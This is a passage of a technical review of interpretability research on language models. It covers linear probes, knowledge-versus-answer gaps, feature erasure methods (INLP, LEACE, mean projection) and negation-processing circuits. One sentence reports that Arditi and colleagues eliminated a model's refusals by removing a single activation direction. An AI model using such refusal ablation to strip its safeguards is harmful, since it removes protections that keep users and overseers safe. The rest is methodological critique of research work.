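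These controls do not settle what the probe detected. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was 98.8% accurate on commonsense stories by layer 4 of 28, which is early for a judgment about causes but unsurprising for a cue in the wording. By contrast, the validity probe in the smallest logic model scored no higher than 0.60 that early. The probe and the answers were also apparently not scored on quite the same items. The probe's accuracy of 0.994 is impossible on 80 items but equals 159 out of 160, which fits scoring it on every question and its reversed variant.

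To rule out the confound, Ding and Zhang wrote six further families of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's answers were both always right on these questions, so the items that best support the probe's reading show no gap between the two. When Ding and Zhang trained the probe without two of the families, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's answers remained perfect.

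They do not report a margin AUC for the 80 stories. Their logit-lens test reached an accuracy of at most 0.583, but it used a fixed threshold, so it cannot rule out a shifted margin. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to all 80 questions, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic items, and a new threshold might correct many of those errors. It is less likely to help Qwen2.5-7B, which answered "yes" to 70% of the questions, almost equally often whether "yes" was right or wrong.

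The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26.3% of the stories when asked plainly whether one thing causes another, but on 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows, one for each causal direction. In the token-level analysis of the arrow format, the correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for A would also score well. However, the model stayed below 40% on a rephrased yes-or-no question whose correct answer was also option A, which is evidence against that explanation. If the arrow result holds, the model can state the causal direction, and its failure on the plain question is due to how the question was asked.

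Ding and Zhang then intervened on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Removing their causal direction cut the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed variant by 96%, compared with 32% for the sham direction and nothing for a random one. But they had picked this direction because such pairs differ most along it, so removing it could be expected to make the outputs more alike. Erasing whatever a linear probe can read about the label cut the difference by only 22%. Setting the position along the causal direction to a more commonsense-like value did not reliably change the answers.

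Replacing the entire activation vector with one from a correctly answered story corrected 24 of 42 errors, compared with 13 for a random replacement. Ding and Zhang describe the replacement as taking place at the model's last block, after which only a normalization step and the unembedding matrix remain. Replacing the whole vector there makes the model give the answer to the story the new vector came from, so the 24 corrections may have occurred only because the two stories often had the same correct answer.

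### Separate directions for the right and the chosen option

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare the correct option with the one a model picks. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

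The size of the gap depended on the benchmark. The knowledge probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the answers of both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its advantage on questions about age-related social bias was 29.3 points for Llama and 9.3 for Qwen. The advantage was only 0.2 points on tests of school and university science, and the probe did no better than the models on questions about medical papers.

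To limit the best-known bias in such tests, a preference for a particular letter or position, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, selected the one with the most balanced choices, and presented every question with its options in several orders. These steps correct some of the bias that a margin baseline would correct, but they cannot remove a preference for the content of an option. On the social-bias questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it on only 13 to 27% of questions, whereas the probe, which had learned from labeled examples how common it is, chose it on 38 to 51%. Adding the same constant to Llama's score for "undetermined" on every question might close much of that gap. The main experiments compare the method with two other ways of changing a model's output at run time, neither of which is a decoder fitted to the model's own scores for the options.

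The two probes use different parts of the activations. In late layers the angle between their subspaces approached 90 degrees, about the same as between random subspaces of that size. Across eight benchmarks, a larger angle correlated with a larger gap in Llama (rank correlation 0.976), but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant in Qwen. The two signals are still related. Park and colleagues found a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8 between how the two subspaces arrange the same questions, well above the 0.2 expected by chance.

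They then used the probes to change the answers. Their method, KAPPA, moves the activations by the smallest amount that makes the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's scores, which it can also amplify. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5% for Llama, close to the probe's 76.3%, and from 58.8% to 64.1% for Qwen. When Qwen wrote free-form answers to the same questions, the gain was only 2.5 points.

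Moving activations along the prediction probe's direction changed the answers, which is evidence that this direction influences the choice. It is not evidence that the knowledge direction does, because KAPPA copies a trained classifier's output into the path that leads to the answer. In principle, a classifier that had never seen the activations could supply that output too.

### Why an AUC minus a detection rate is not a gap

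Medical triage is a more practical test, because a model has to recognize patients who need urgent attention. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues report the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

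The subtraction compares two different kinds of measure. A detection rate depends on the chosen threshold and ignores false alarms, while an AUC takes false alarms into account across all thresholds. A classifier that ranked every case perfectly but used a strict threshold could have an AUC of 100% and detect only 45% of hazards, which would produce a gap of 55 points between two measures of the same classifier. A model that called every case hazardous would detect every hazard and show a negative gap, even though it could not tell hazardous cases from safe ones.

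Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. Qwen was right on 281 of the 400 cases, or 70%, including 216 of the 256 harmless cases, which it cleared. The probe was right on 96%, so the gap is 26 points, about half the reported figure.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the answers were scored. The model wrote free text, and a program searched it for phrases such as "call your doctor". Advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider" did not match, so it counted as a missed hazard. With a refined list of phrases, the detection rate rose to 72.9%. There is no margin baseline here because the model never chose between two fixed answers.

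The probe's score is also hard to interpret. One doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and these include 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 are real messages from patient encounters, almost all harmless. A classifier that only recognized the doctor's cases and labeled them all hazardous would be right 80% of the time. The probe also reached an AUC of 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, using activations averaged over all input tokens. A classifier given only a list of the words in each message might score similarly. Without a baseline of that kind, the 98.2% figure is weak evidence of what the model itself had computed.

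Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using the internal signal to improve answers. In Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the values of concepts linked to hazards. In Qwen, they set features of a sparse autoencoder to the values typical of detected hazards. They also shifted Qwen's activations at two layers from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones.

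| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (best setting) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect, although 3,695 of them were statistically associated with hazards. At a strength of 1, both pushes in Qwen corrected some misses but caused just as many new ones. The strongest push worked best but left 76% of the misses uncorrected.

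Even that result may be too favorable. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so an intervention that made the model flag hazards more often in general would look like an improvement. Basu and colleagues also calculated the push from the same 144 cases they tested it on, and they ran out of computing time before trying a random push at the highest strength. They interpret the failed repairs as a sign that models hold knowledge that current methods cannot draw out. The failures are equally consistent with the probe having detected differences in wording that never affected the model's advice.

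### A limit of every such comparison

A probe can detect an error almost perfectly without indicating how the model will respond to it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. In all five configurations they tested, a probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUC above 0.98. It also recognized types of error absent from its training data, with an AUC above 0.91 in every case.

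Goel and colleagues compared the probe with six measures of uncertainty in the model's output, the best of which reached 0.694. One of the six, the average difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, resembles a margin, but the models were solving arithmetic problems and were not asked whether an earlier step was wrong. A margin baseline would need that question, with YES and NO as the possible answers.

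Among the corrupted problems, the same probe did not predict which ones would end in a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have got right (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53). This may be partly because it was trained to detect corruption, not failure. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not improve accordingly. They claim only that the error is decodable, not that it causes the wrong answers.

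The verification study has the same limitation. Villuri and colleagues fitted their threshold to the model's output scores and did not change the activations, so they know that the margin and the probe both track validity but not whether one depends on the other. One model could calculate its margin from the direction that a probe reads, and another from a separate signal that happens to agree, yet both could produce identical probe scores, margins and answers on the same items. They would differ only when the probed direction was removed and the models were run again.

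## Experiments that remove the feature from the task or from the model

Researchers can test whether a decodable feature matters to a model by removing it from the task or from the model. In the first kind of experiment, they train a model on data in which the feature doesn't help with the task, then check whether a probe finds it anyway. This tests whether a feature can be decodable without having been useful in training. In the second kind, they erase the feature from a trained model's activations, let the remaining layers run, and compare the answers. Only the second kind gives evidence about whether a particular model uses the feature, and it is hard to interpret when the answers stay the same.

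### Training data that makes a feature useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, started from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense is the same throughout this subset, it can't help a model choose between the labels. They built a second subset with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and a third with only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

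They trained entailment models on each subset and probed them for the contrast that the subset lacked, for example whether the main verb of a new sentence is past or present. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many pairs from the whole of MultiNLI. The models predate transformers. One adds up word vectors, and the others are recurrent networks that read each sentence in both directions. The probe was a small neural network, not a linear classifier. For a recurrent network that averages its states, its accuracy was as follows, with guessing at 50%:

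| Feature | Feature varied in training | Feature constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all the models, the largest loss from holding a feature constant was 2.6 points. The models trained on past-tense pairs were also slightly better than the comparison models at judging entailment between past-tense sentences, which confirms that they did not need the contrast in tense.

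A probe could score well on tense by memorizing that "walked" is past and "walks" is present. Ravichander and colleagues ruled this out by splitting the probe's data by vocabulary, so that none of the verbs whose tense it was tested on had appeared in its training data. Memorization wouldn't help with new verbs, so the probe must have been using something that past-tense verbs have in common in the activations.

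Much of the probe's accuracy on tense came from the word vectors. The models began with GloVe vectors, a standard set pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random vectors instead and trained on the whole of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. With random vectors, accuracy was again about the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

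Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to test whether a network encodes noise. Its "sentences" are strings of the letters a and b, and one string follows from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. Although the c was irrelevant to the task, a probe on the network's final state detected it well above chance. When the network had fewer units, the probe's accuracy fell while task accuracy held steady, which suggests that networks encode irrelevant features when they have spare capacity.

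These experiments show that a feature can be decodable without ever having helped the model perform its task, but not that a model trained on ordinary data ignores tense. Training also does not push a network to discard a constant feature, because there is no penalty for passing it along. The parser-based rules that selected the subsets agreed with the standard probing labels on only 88 to 89% of sentences, so the subsets were not perfectly pure.

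### Erasing a feature from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased features from BERT itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activation vector *h*.
2. Remove the classifier's direction *w* from every vector: *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*. Nothing along *w* remains, so this classifier now gives every item the same score.
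3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new classifier scores no more than one point above always guessing the most frequent label.
4. Feed the remaining vectors to the rest of the model and measure how its answers change.

Steps 1 to 3 are known as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If the matrix *R*ᵢ keeps only the directions found in round *i*, the whole procedure multiplies *h* by

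P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

Removing any direction from the vectors may damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. As a second control, they restored the erased feature by attaching a code for the correct label to each vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing feature can account for the damage.

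They applied the procedure to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it and did so about 94% of the time.

| Erased feature | Directions removed | Probe before erasure (most frequent label) | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
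| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

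Phrase boundaries look like the clearest case of a feature that is decodable but unused. The probe decoded them easily, but erasing them did not impair word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them only in earlier layers.

Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT changed its predictions in a way that fits the feature. Its accuracy at filling in a hidden word fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In one sentence, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

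Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a feature and the damage from erasing it (p = 0.871), and concluded that high accuracy does not imply that the model uses the feature. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for this conclusion than the correlation is. Raw accuracy makes the named-entity probe look better than it is, because always guessing the most frequent label is already 86% accurate. Ranking the features by how much the probe improves on that guess gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage, though six features are too few to establish either result.

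The damage also always increases with the number of directions removed, which ranges from 22 to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The table therefore cannot show which feature matters most, and Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the features for this reason.

### Erasing what entailment depends on

Nobody knows in advance how much word prediction should depend on phrase boundaries, so nobody can tell whether the method got the right answer. Entailment allows a stricter test. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used sentence pairs that differ in one noun phrase, like the plants-and-flowers items. By construction, the correct label depends on just two features:

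- The lexical relation between the exchanged phrases, where the new one is more general, more specific or unrelated.
- The monotonicity of the context, which is upward if a more general phrase keeps the sentence true and downward if a more specific one does, as under negation.

The models were versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. Two RoBERTa models had extra training on *HELP*, the word-replacement dataset, and solved about 80% of the items. Probes on their last layer could decode both features. Rozanova and colleagues erased the features from the vector that enters the classification head, the part of the network that outputs the label. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

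| Erased feature | roberta-large-mnli-help: probe | Task | roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning: probe | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | −40.4 | +0.06 | −36.5 | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | −46.2 | −0.09 | −43.3 | 0 |
| Both, as one combined feature | −44.0 | +0.32 | −49.6 | −1.67 |
| The entailment label itself | −37.5 | −1.57 | −24.9 | −16.53 |

The logic of amnesic probing implies that neither model uses lexical relation or monotonicity. That conclusion could be right if the models solve the items with some other cue that correlates with the label. Rozanova and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot exclude it.

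The last row counts against the defender. A model's head must get the label from this vector, whatever cue the model relies on. In the first model, erasing the label lowered a new probe's accuracy from 78% to 41%, yet the head still gave the right label for about 78% of items. The vector therefore still contained the label in a form the head could use.

Rozanova and colleagues describe the head as linear. If so, the head is a linear classifier that succeeds where the new probe fails, so the search for directions must have stopped too early. But the usual RoBERTa head also has a nonlinear layer, which may pick up what linear probes cannot. Either way, the erasure was incomplete, so the unchanged answers are not evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

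Redundancy makes the problem worse, because INLP removes few directions for a feature with two or three values, and the vectors have many dimensions. The random control does not help, since removing a few random directions never affected the task either. INLP also removed few directions for phrase boundaries in BERT, which have two values, so the finding that BERT does not use them is less secure than it looked.

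In weaker models, erasure sometimes improved the answers. A RoBERTa model without the *HELP* training gained 9 points after erasure of the lexical relation, and one BERT model gained almost 14 after erasure of the combined feature. Perhaps removing a direction also moved badly placed margins closer to their threshold. A shift in the opposite direction could cause a drop in accuracy, and Rozanova and colleagues do not report whether the margins still ranked the items correctly.

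### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues then turned the procedure around. Mnestic probing keeps the directions that INLP found and removes everything else, so it multiplies the vector by

I − P = R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ

They added the directions back in the order INLP had found them and measured task accuracy after each step. Accuracy rose immediately, and much more steeply than with random directions, when they added directions for the entailment label or for the combination of the two features. It rose almost as steeply with directions for lexical relation. Directions for monotonicity did not clearly outperform random ones.

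Three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector and sometimes fell far below it. If so few can be enough, the vector must hold many overlapping copies of what the head needs, and removing a few will leave others in place. A single random baseline, as in the original amnesic study, can therefore mislead by chance.

Mnestic probing shows that the directions for lexical relation contain enough information for the head to use, but not that the head depends on them when the rest of the vector is present. The steep rise in accuracy for the entailment label is also unsurprising, because those directions predict the label the head has to output. Accuracy tends to rise as any directions are restored, so the method is informative only when compared with several random selections of the same number of directions.

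### Smaller cuts

INLP can remove too much as well as too little. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, proves that linear classifiers cannot do better than a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average activation vector. Suppose the averages for two labels differ by (2, 1), and the second coordinate is so noisy that a classifier uses only the first. INLP's first round removes the first coordinate, leaving averages that differ by (0, 1). Its second round removes the second coordinate, leaving nothing of the vector. Removing the direction (2, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one step and preserved the perpendicular direction.

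Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average representation for that label and the average for the others. It therefore removes 12 directions for 12 tags, whereas INLP removed 264.

LEACE makes the smallest change that equalizes the averages. For two labels, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the average of all vectors, Σ the covariance matrix and *g* = Σ⁻¹δ. The formula then reduces to

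r(h) = h − [*g* · (h − μ) / (*g* · δ)] δ

The direction *g* is good for reading the feature because it gives less weight to noisy coordinates. LEACE measures the feature along *g* but subtracts it along δ. In the example, it would estimate the feature mostly from the clean first coordinate and then shift the vector along (2, 1).

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasing the feature and, after the slash, word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, word accuracy was 94.1%.

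| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three features. The original finding for the 45 tags therefore did not replicate, partly because INLP needed 765 directions this time instead of 585. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost nothing, while erasing the feature always did clear damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8%, which is above the starting point, so this control is lenient. Elazar and colleagues had already found that adding labels and retraining gains 3 to 4 points without any erasure.

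The better methods drastically change the estimates of importance. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The 45 tags now matter more than grammatical relations, which reverses the original order. These results come from single runs on one model, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for phrase boundaries, where repeating the experiment would have been most useful. Mean projection is also sensitive to outliers, which can shift an average and therefore the direction the method removes.

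LEACE also makes a null result easier to interpret when applied to the network's final state. If the output step is linear, the margin is a weighted sum of that state's components, so erasing a two-valued feature gives the two groups it defines the same average margin. Erasing the feature at an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can rebuild it.

Elazar and colleagues observed this in BERT. After they erased the 12 tags at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) finds the same in a non-language model. One attention step after LEACE erased the feature, it was almost as decodable as before.

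Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* also introduced, addresses this by erasing the feature again at every layer. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses it to erase syntactic features from transformers that translate sentences or convert them into logical form. Probes on the encoder's last layer then recovered these features with at most 9.7% accuracy, while word-by-word translation got only slightly worse.

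### Completeness and selectivity

Checks like these measure two separate properties of an intervention. It is complete if it fully changes the model's encoding of the target feature, and selective if it leaves other features alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score both properties from 0 to 1. They train separate validation probes on data not used to design the intervention, then compare the probes' predictions before and after it.

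Their task was verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the missing verb should be "locks", because "boy" is singular. The target feature is the number of the subject, and the feature to protect is the number of the distracting noun "keys". If an intervention erases the target completely, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of one half each. If it swaps singular for plural, the probe should give the new value a probability of one.

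| Intervention on the last layer | Type | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. It changed the encoding completely, whereas after INLP the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep reversed nearly all of BERT's correct verb choices, which is good evidence that BERT's output depends on this encoding. At the last layer, though, the grammatical number of the subject is hard to distinguish from that of the verb BERT is about to produce.

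The low scores for erasure may mean that INLP leaves much of the feature behind, or that the validation probe fails on vectors unlike any it was trained on. Canby and colleagues favor the second explanation, since an English subject has to be singular or plural and no sentence corresponds to an erased number. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations, because a probe that confidently answered "plural" for every erased vector would yield a completeness of zero, even though its answers would contain no information about the original number.

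For a related reason, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to symptoms in a disease-detection task. A symptom can be absent, whereas the paper calls erasure ill-defined for features such as gender or occupation. Lexical relation and monotonicity are like grammatical number in this respect, since every item in the entailment dataset has some value of each. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because they copy a value from another real input.

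*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that even under the most favorable conditions for learning a single feature, a probe also gives weight to other features. Removing the probe's direction therefore removes part of those features too. Canby and colleagues found no method that was both complete and selective. In BERT, the nonlinear swaps did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. They did not test LEACE.

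### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, RoBERTa and older networks. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran this kind of test on GPT-2, which writes text from left to right as current models do. For each of five linguistic features, they found the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for decoding it, removed them, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 3.42 for the intact model and 6.94 after removing 96 random heads. It was 7.64 after removing the heads for named entities and 7.39 after removing those for coreference.

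Li and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not reflect importance. But their two rankings of the five features differ only in the position of part of speech, which is first by probe accuracy and third by importance. Random removal also accounts for most of the damage in every case, so the features themselves have small effects.

Newer studies have repeated parts of the design. *LEACE* uses concept scrubbing to measure how far large language models rely on part of speech. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests INLP and LEACE on three language models with newly trained probes and finds that both methods reduce what a linear probe can read. It generates no answers after the erasure, so it does not test whether the models use the erased information. The probes have to be new because a probe can compensate for shrunken directions with larger weights. In the same paper,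 a softer filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them left the accuracy of retrained probes unchanged at 0.893.

Removal can have large effects on current models. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), eliminated a model's refusals by removing a single direction from every layer. The 2026 paper uses erasure to study both what models report about their own risk-taking and the risks they take. By contrast, erasing the linearly decodable label had only a small effect in Ding and Zhang's experiment on causal questions. None of these studies erases lexical relation or monotonicity and then measures entailment answers, so the puzzle Rozanova and colleagues found remains untested on current models.

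In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) pushed activations along a probe's direction instead of removing it, and measured the change in the answer's margin over its best competitor. The experiment covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 from the earliest checkpoint, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the push had no more effect than one in a random direction. It lowered the margin in four others, all early in training, and raised it in one. Xun calls such features readable before they are causal.

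The result is a reason not to use probe directions to control a model, but it does not show that the models ignore the feature. The standard push had length 1, which is small if the activations vary much more than that along the probe's direction, although Xun reports that stronger pushes had no effect either. The feature may also affect the later layers through a different direction from the probe's.

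## Experiments on the components that process negation

Erasing a direction or pushing along it shows whether the answer changes, but not which parts of the model cause the change. To find those parts, researchers can switch off or replace the output of individual attention blocks, heads and feedforward blocks. Negation suits this approach because adding one word should change the answer, so each negated prompt can be compared with the same prompt without the negation.

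### A shift that stops short of the right answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has a positive twin, with "indeed" in place of "not", and the model must choose between two answers, here "dog" and "frog". The researchers phrased each of 162 questions in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts.

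| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |

If Llama ignored "not", it would choose "frog" both times and be right on only about 5% of negated prompts. Its actual accuracy was 50.5%, about what guessing would give, so "not" must have reversed its choice in at least 45% of the pairs.

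Sensitivity measures whether negation moves the model's preference in the right direction at all. Let Δ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(positive prompt)

The model answers the negated prompt correctly only if Δ is above zero, which sensitivity does not require. Suppose Δ is −6 after the positive prompt and −1 after the negated one. The pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still answers "frog". A shift from −6 to −5.9 would count equally.

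Like AUC, sensitivity does not depend on a threshold, but it compares each negated prompt only with its own twin. The lead of "frog" over "dog" may be much larger or smaller than the un-negated answer's lead in another pair. High sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that one fitted threshold could correct the answers, as one did for Villuri and colleagues' model that answered YES to everything.

The measure can also overstate how well the models process negation. After positive prompts the models strongly favor "frog", so anything that weakened their preferences would move Δ in the right direction, even if it had nothing to do with negation. Zhou and colleagues checked their result against randomly chosen pairs of words, which almost never produced an average shift as large. However, the models have no strong preference between random words to begin with, so the check does not rule out a general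 weakening of preferences. The experiments that intervene on the models are better evidence.

### Late attention favors the un-negated answer

At the word "amphibian", both prompts feed the same vector into the network, so any later difference between the two states at that word must come from earlier tokens through attention. Zhou and colleagues reduced these states to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier. By layer 4, it separated positive from negated prompts almost perfectly on held-out data. The classifier only had to detect which of two words the prompt had used earlier. Its success therefore shows that information about "not" has reached "amphibian", but it doesn't show that the model has computed which animals qualify. Detecting whether a statement is true is harder, and some truth probes fail on negated statements.

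To find out where the answer goes wrong, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers so that a token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, a marker without content. This stops the token from taking in information from the rest of the prompt. Attention heads tend to attend to the marker when they are otherwise inactive, and the final token already places 64 to 80% of its attention on these two positions, so the change should disrupt the model less than it might seem.

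Zhou and colleagues turned off attention from a chosen layer through the last one, trying every starting layer. Llama did best with attention off from layer 17 of 32, which raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.9% with attention off from layer 18. Accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to normal. Attention in the later layers thus adds little on positive prompts, but on negated prompts it promotes the answer that would be right without the negation. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some heads in these layers respond to familiar associations, such as that between "amphibian" and "frog", and call them shortcut heads. Across OLMo-2's public training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then partly recovered, which would fit a shortcut learned early.

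The intervention removes little more than a third of each model's errors. Llama still gets 32.2% of the negated prompts wrong, and Mistral 34.1%. These figures favor the intervention, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer on the same prompts they report. Choosing the heads more precisely might correct more errors. In the remaining cases, the model may also never have had a strong enough preference for the right answer.

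For a more detailed picture, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in a few neighboring layers at a time. They gave each prompt several right and wrong answers and averaged their logits. In Llama, accuracy dropped sharply when they switched off attention around layer 14, rose when they switched it off around layer 17, and changed little later in the network. The layers that carry negation to the answer are therefore close to those that work against it. Replacing attention outputs with those from the positive twin also pointed to the middle layers.

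### Constructing "not Y" or suppressing Y

Two main accounts describe what the helpful layers do. On the construction account, the model builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not a gas" favors "solid" and "liquid". On the suppression account, the model promotes everything in the wider category and then lowers whatever has the excluded property. Earlier studies of language models found heads that lower the logits of the words they attend to, which suggests suppression, but some neuroscience research supports construction.

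Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 at the end of each prompt. When the prompt excluded gases, these outputs promoted "solid", and when it excluded places near the ocean, they promoted "inland". They also suppressed words for the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Another language model judged the ten words that each layer promoted or suppressed most. With Y as the excluded concept, it found a promoted word related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts and a suppressed word related to Y for more than 30%. In Llama, both counts peaked at layer 14, where switching off attention did the most damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress Y, with construction more prominent.

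The agreement about layer 14 is good evidence that these outputs matter for negation, but the comparison between 80% and 30% is much weaker. A prompt counted if even one of 90 words fit, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The judge's instructions were also lenient, since one example accepts "Remaining" for "not biodegradable". A count on the positive prompts would have shown how often such matches occur by chance. Counting recognizable words also does not measure how much either process contributes to the difference between the two logits.

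Zhou and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for construction in later feedforward blocks. They inspected about 50 features on each of roughly 20 prompts and found recognizable ones for eight prompts. One feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source.

### When the correction is too weak

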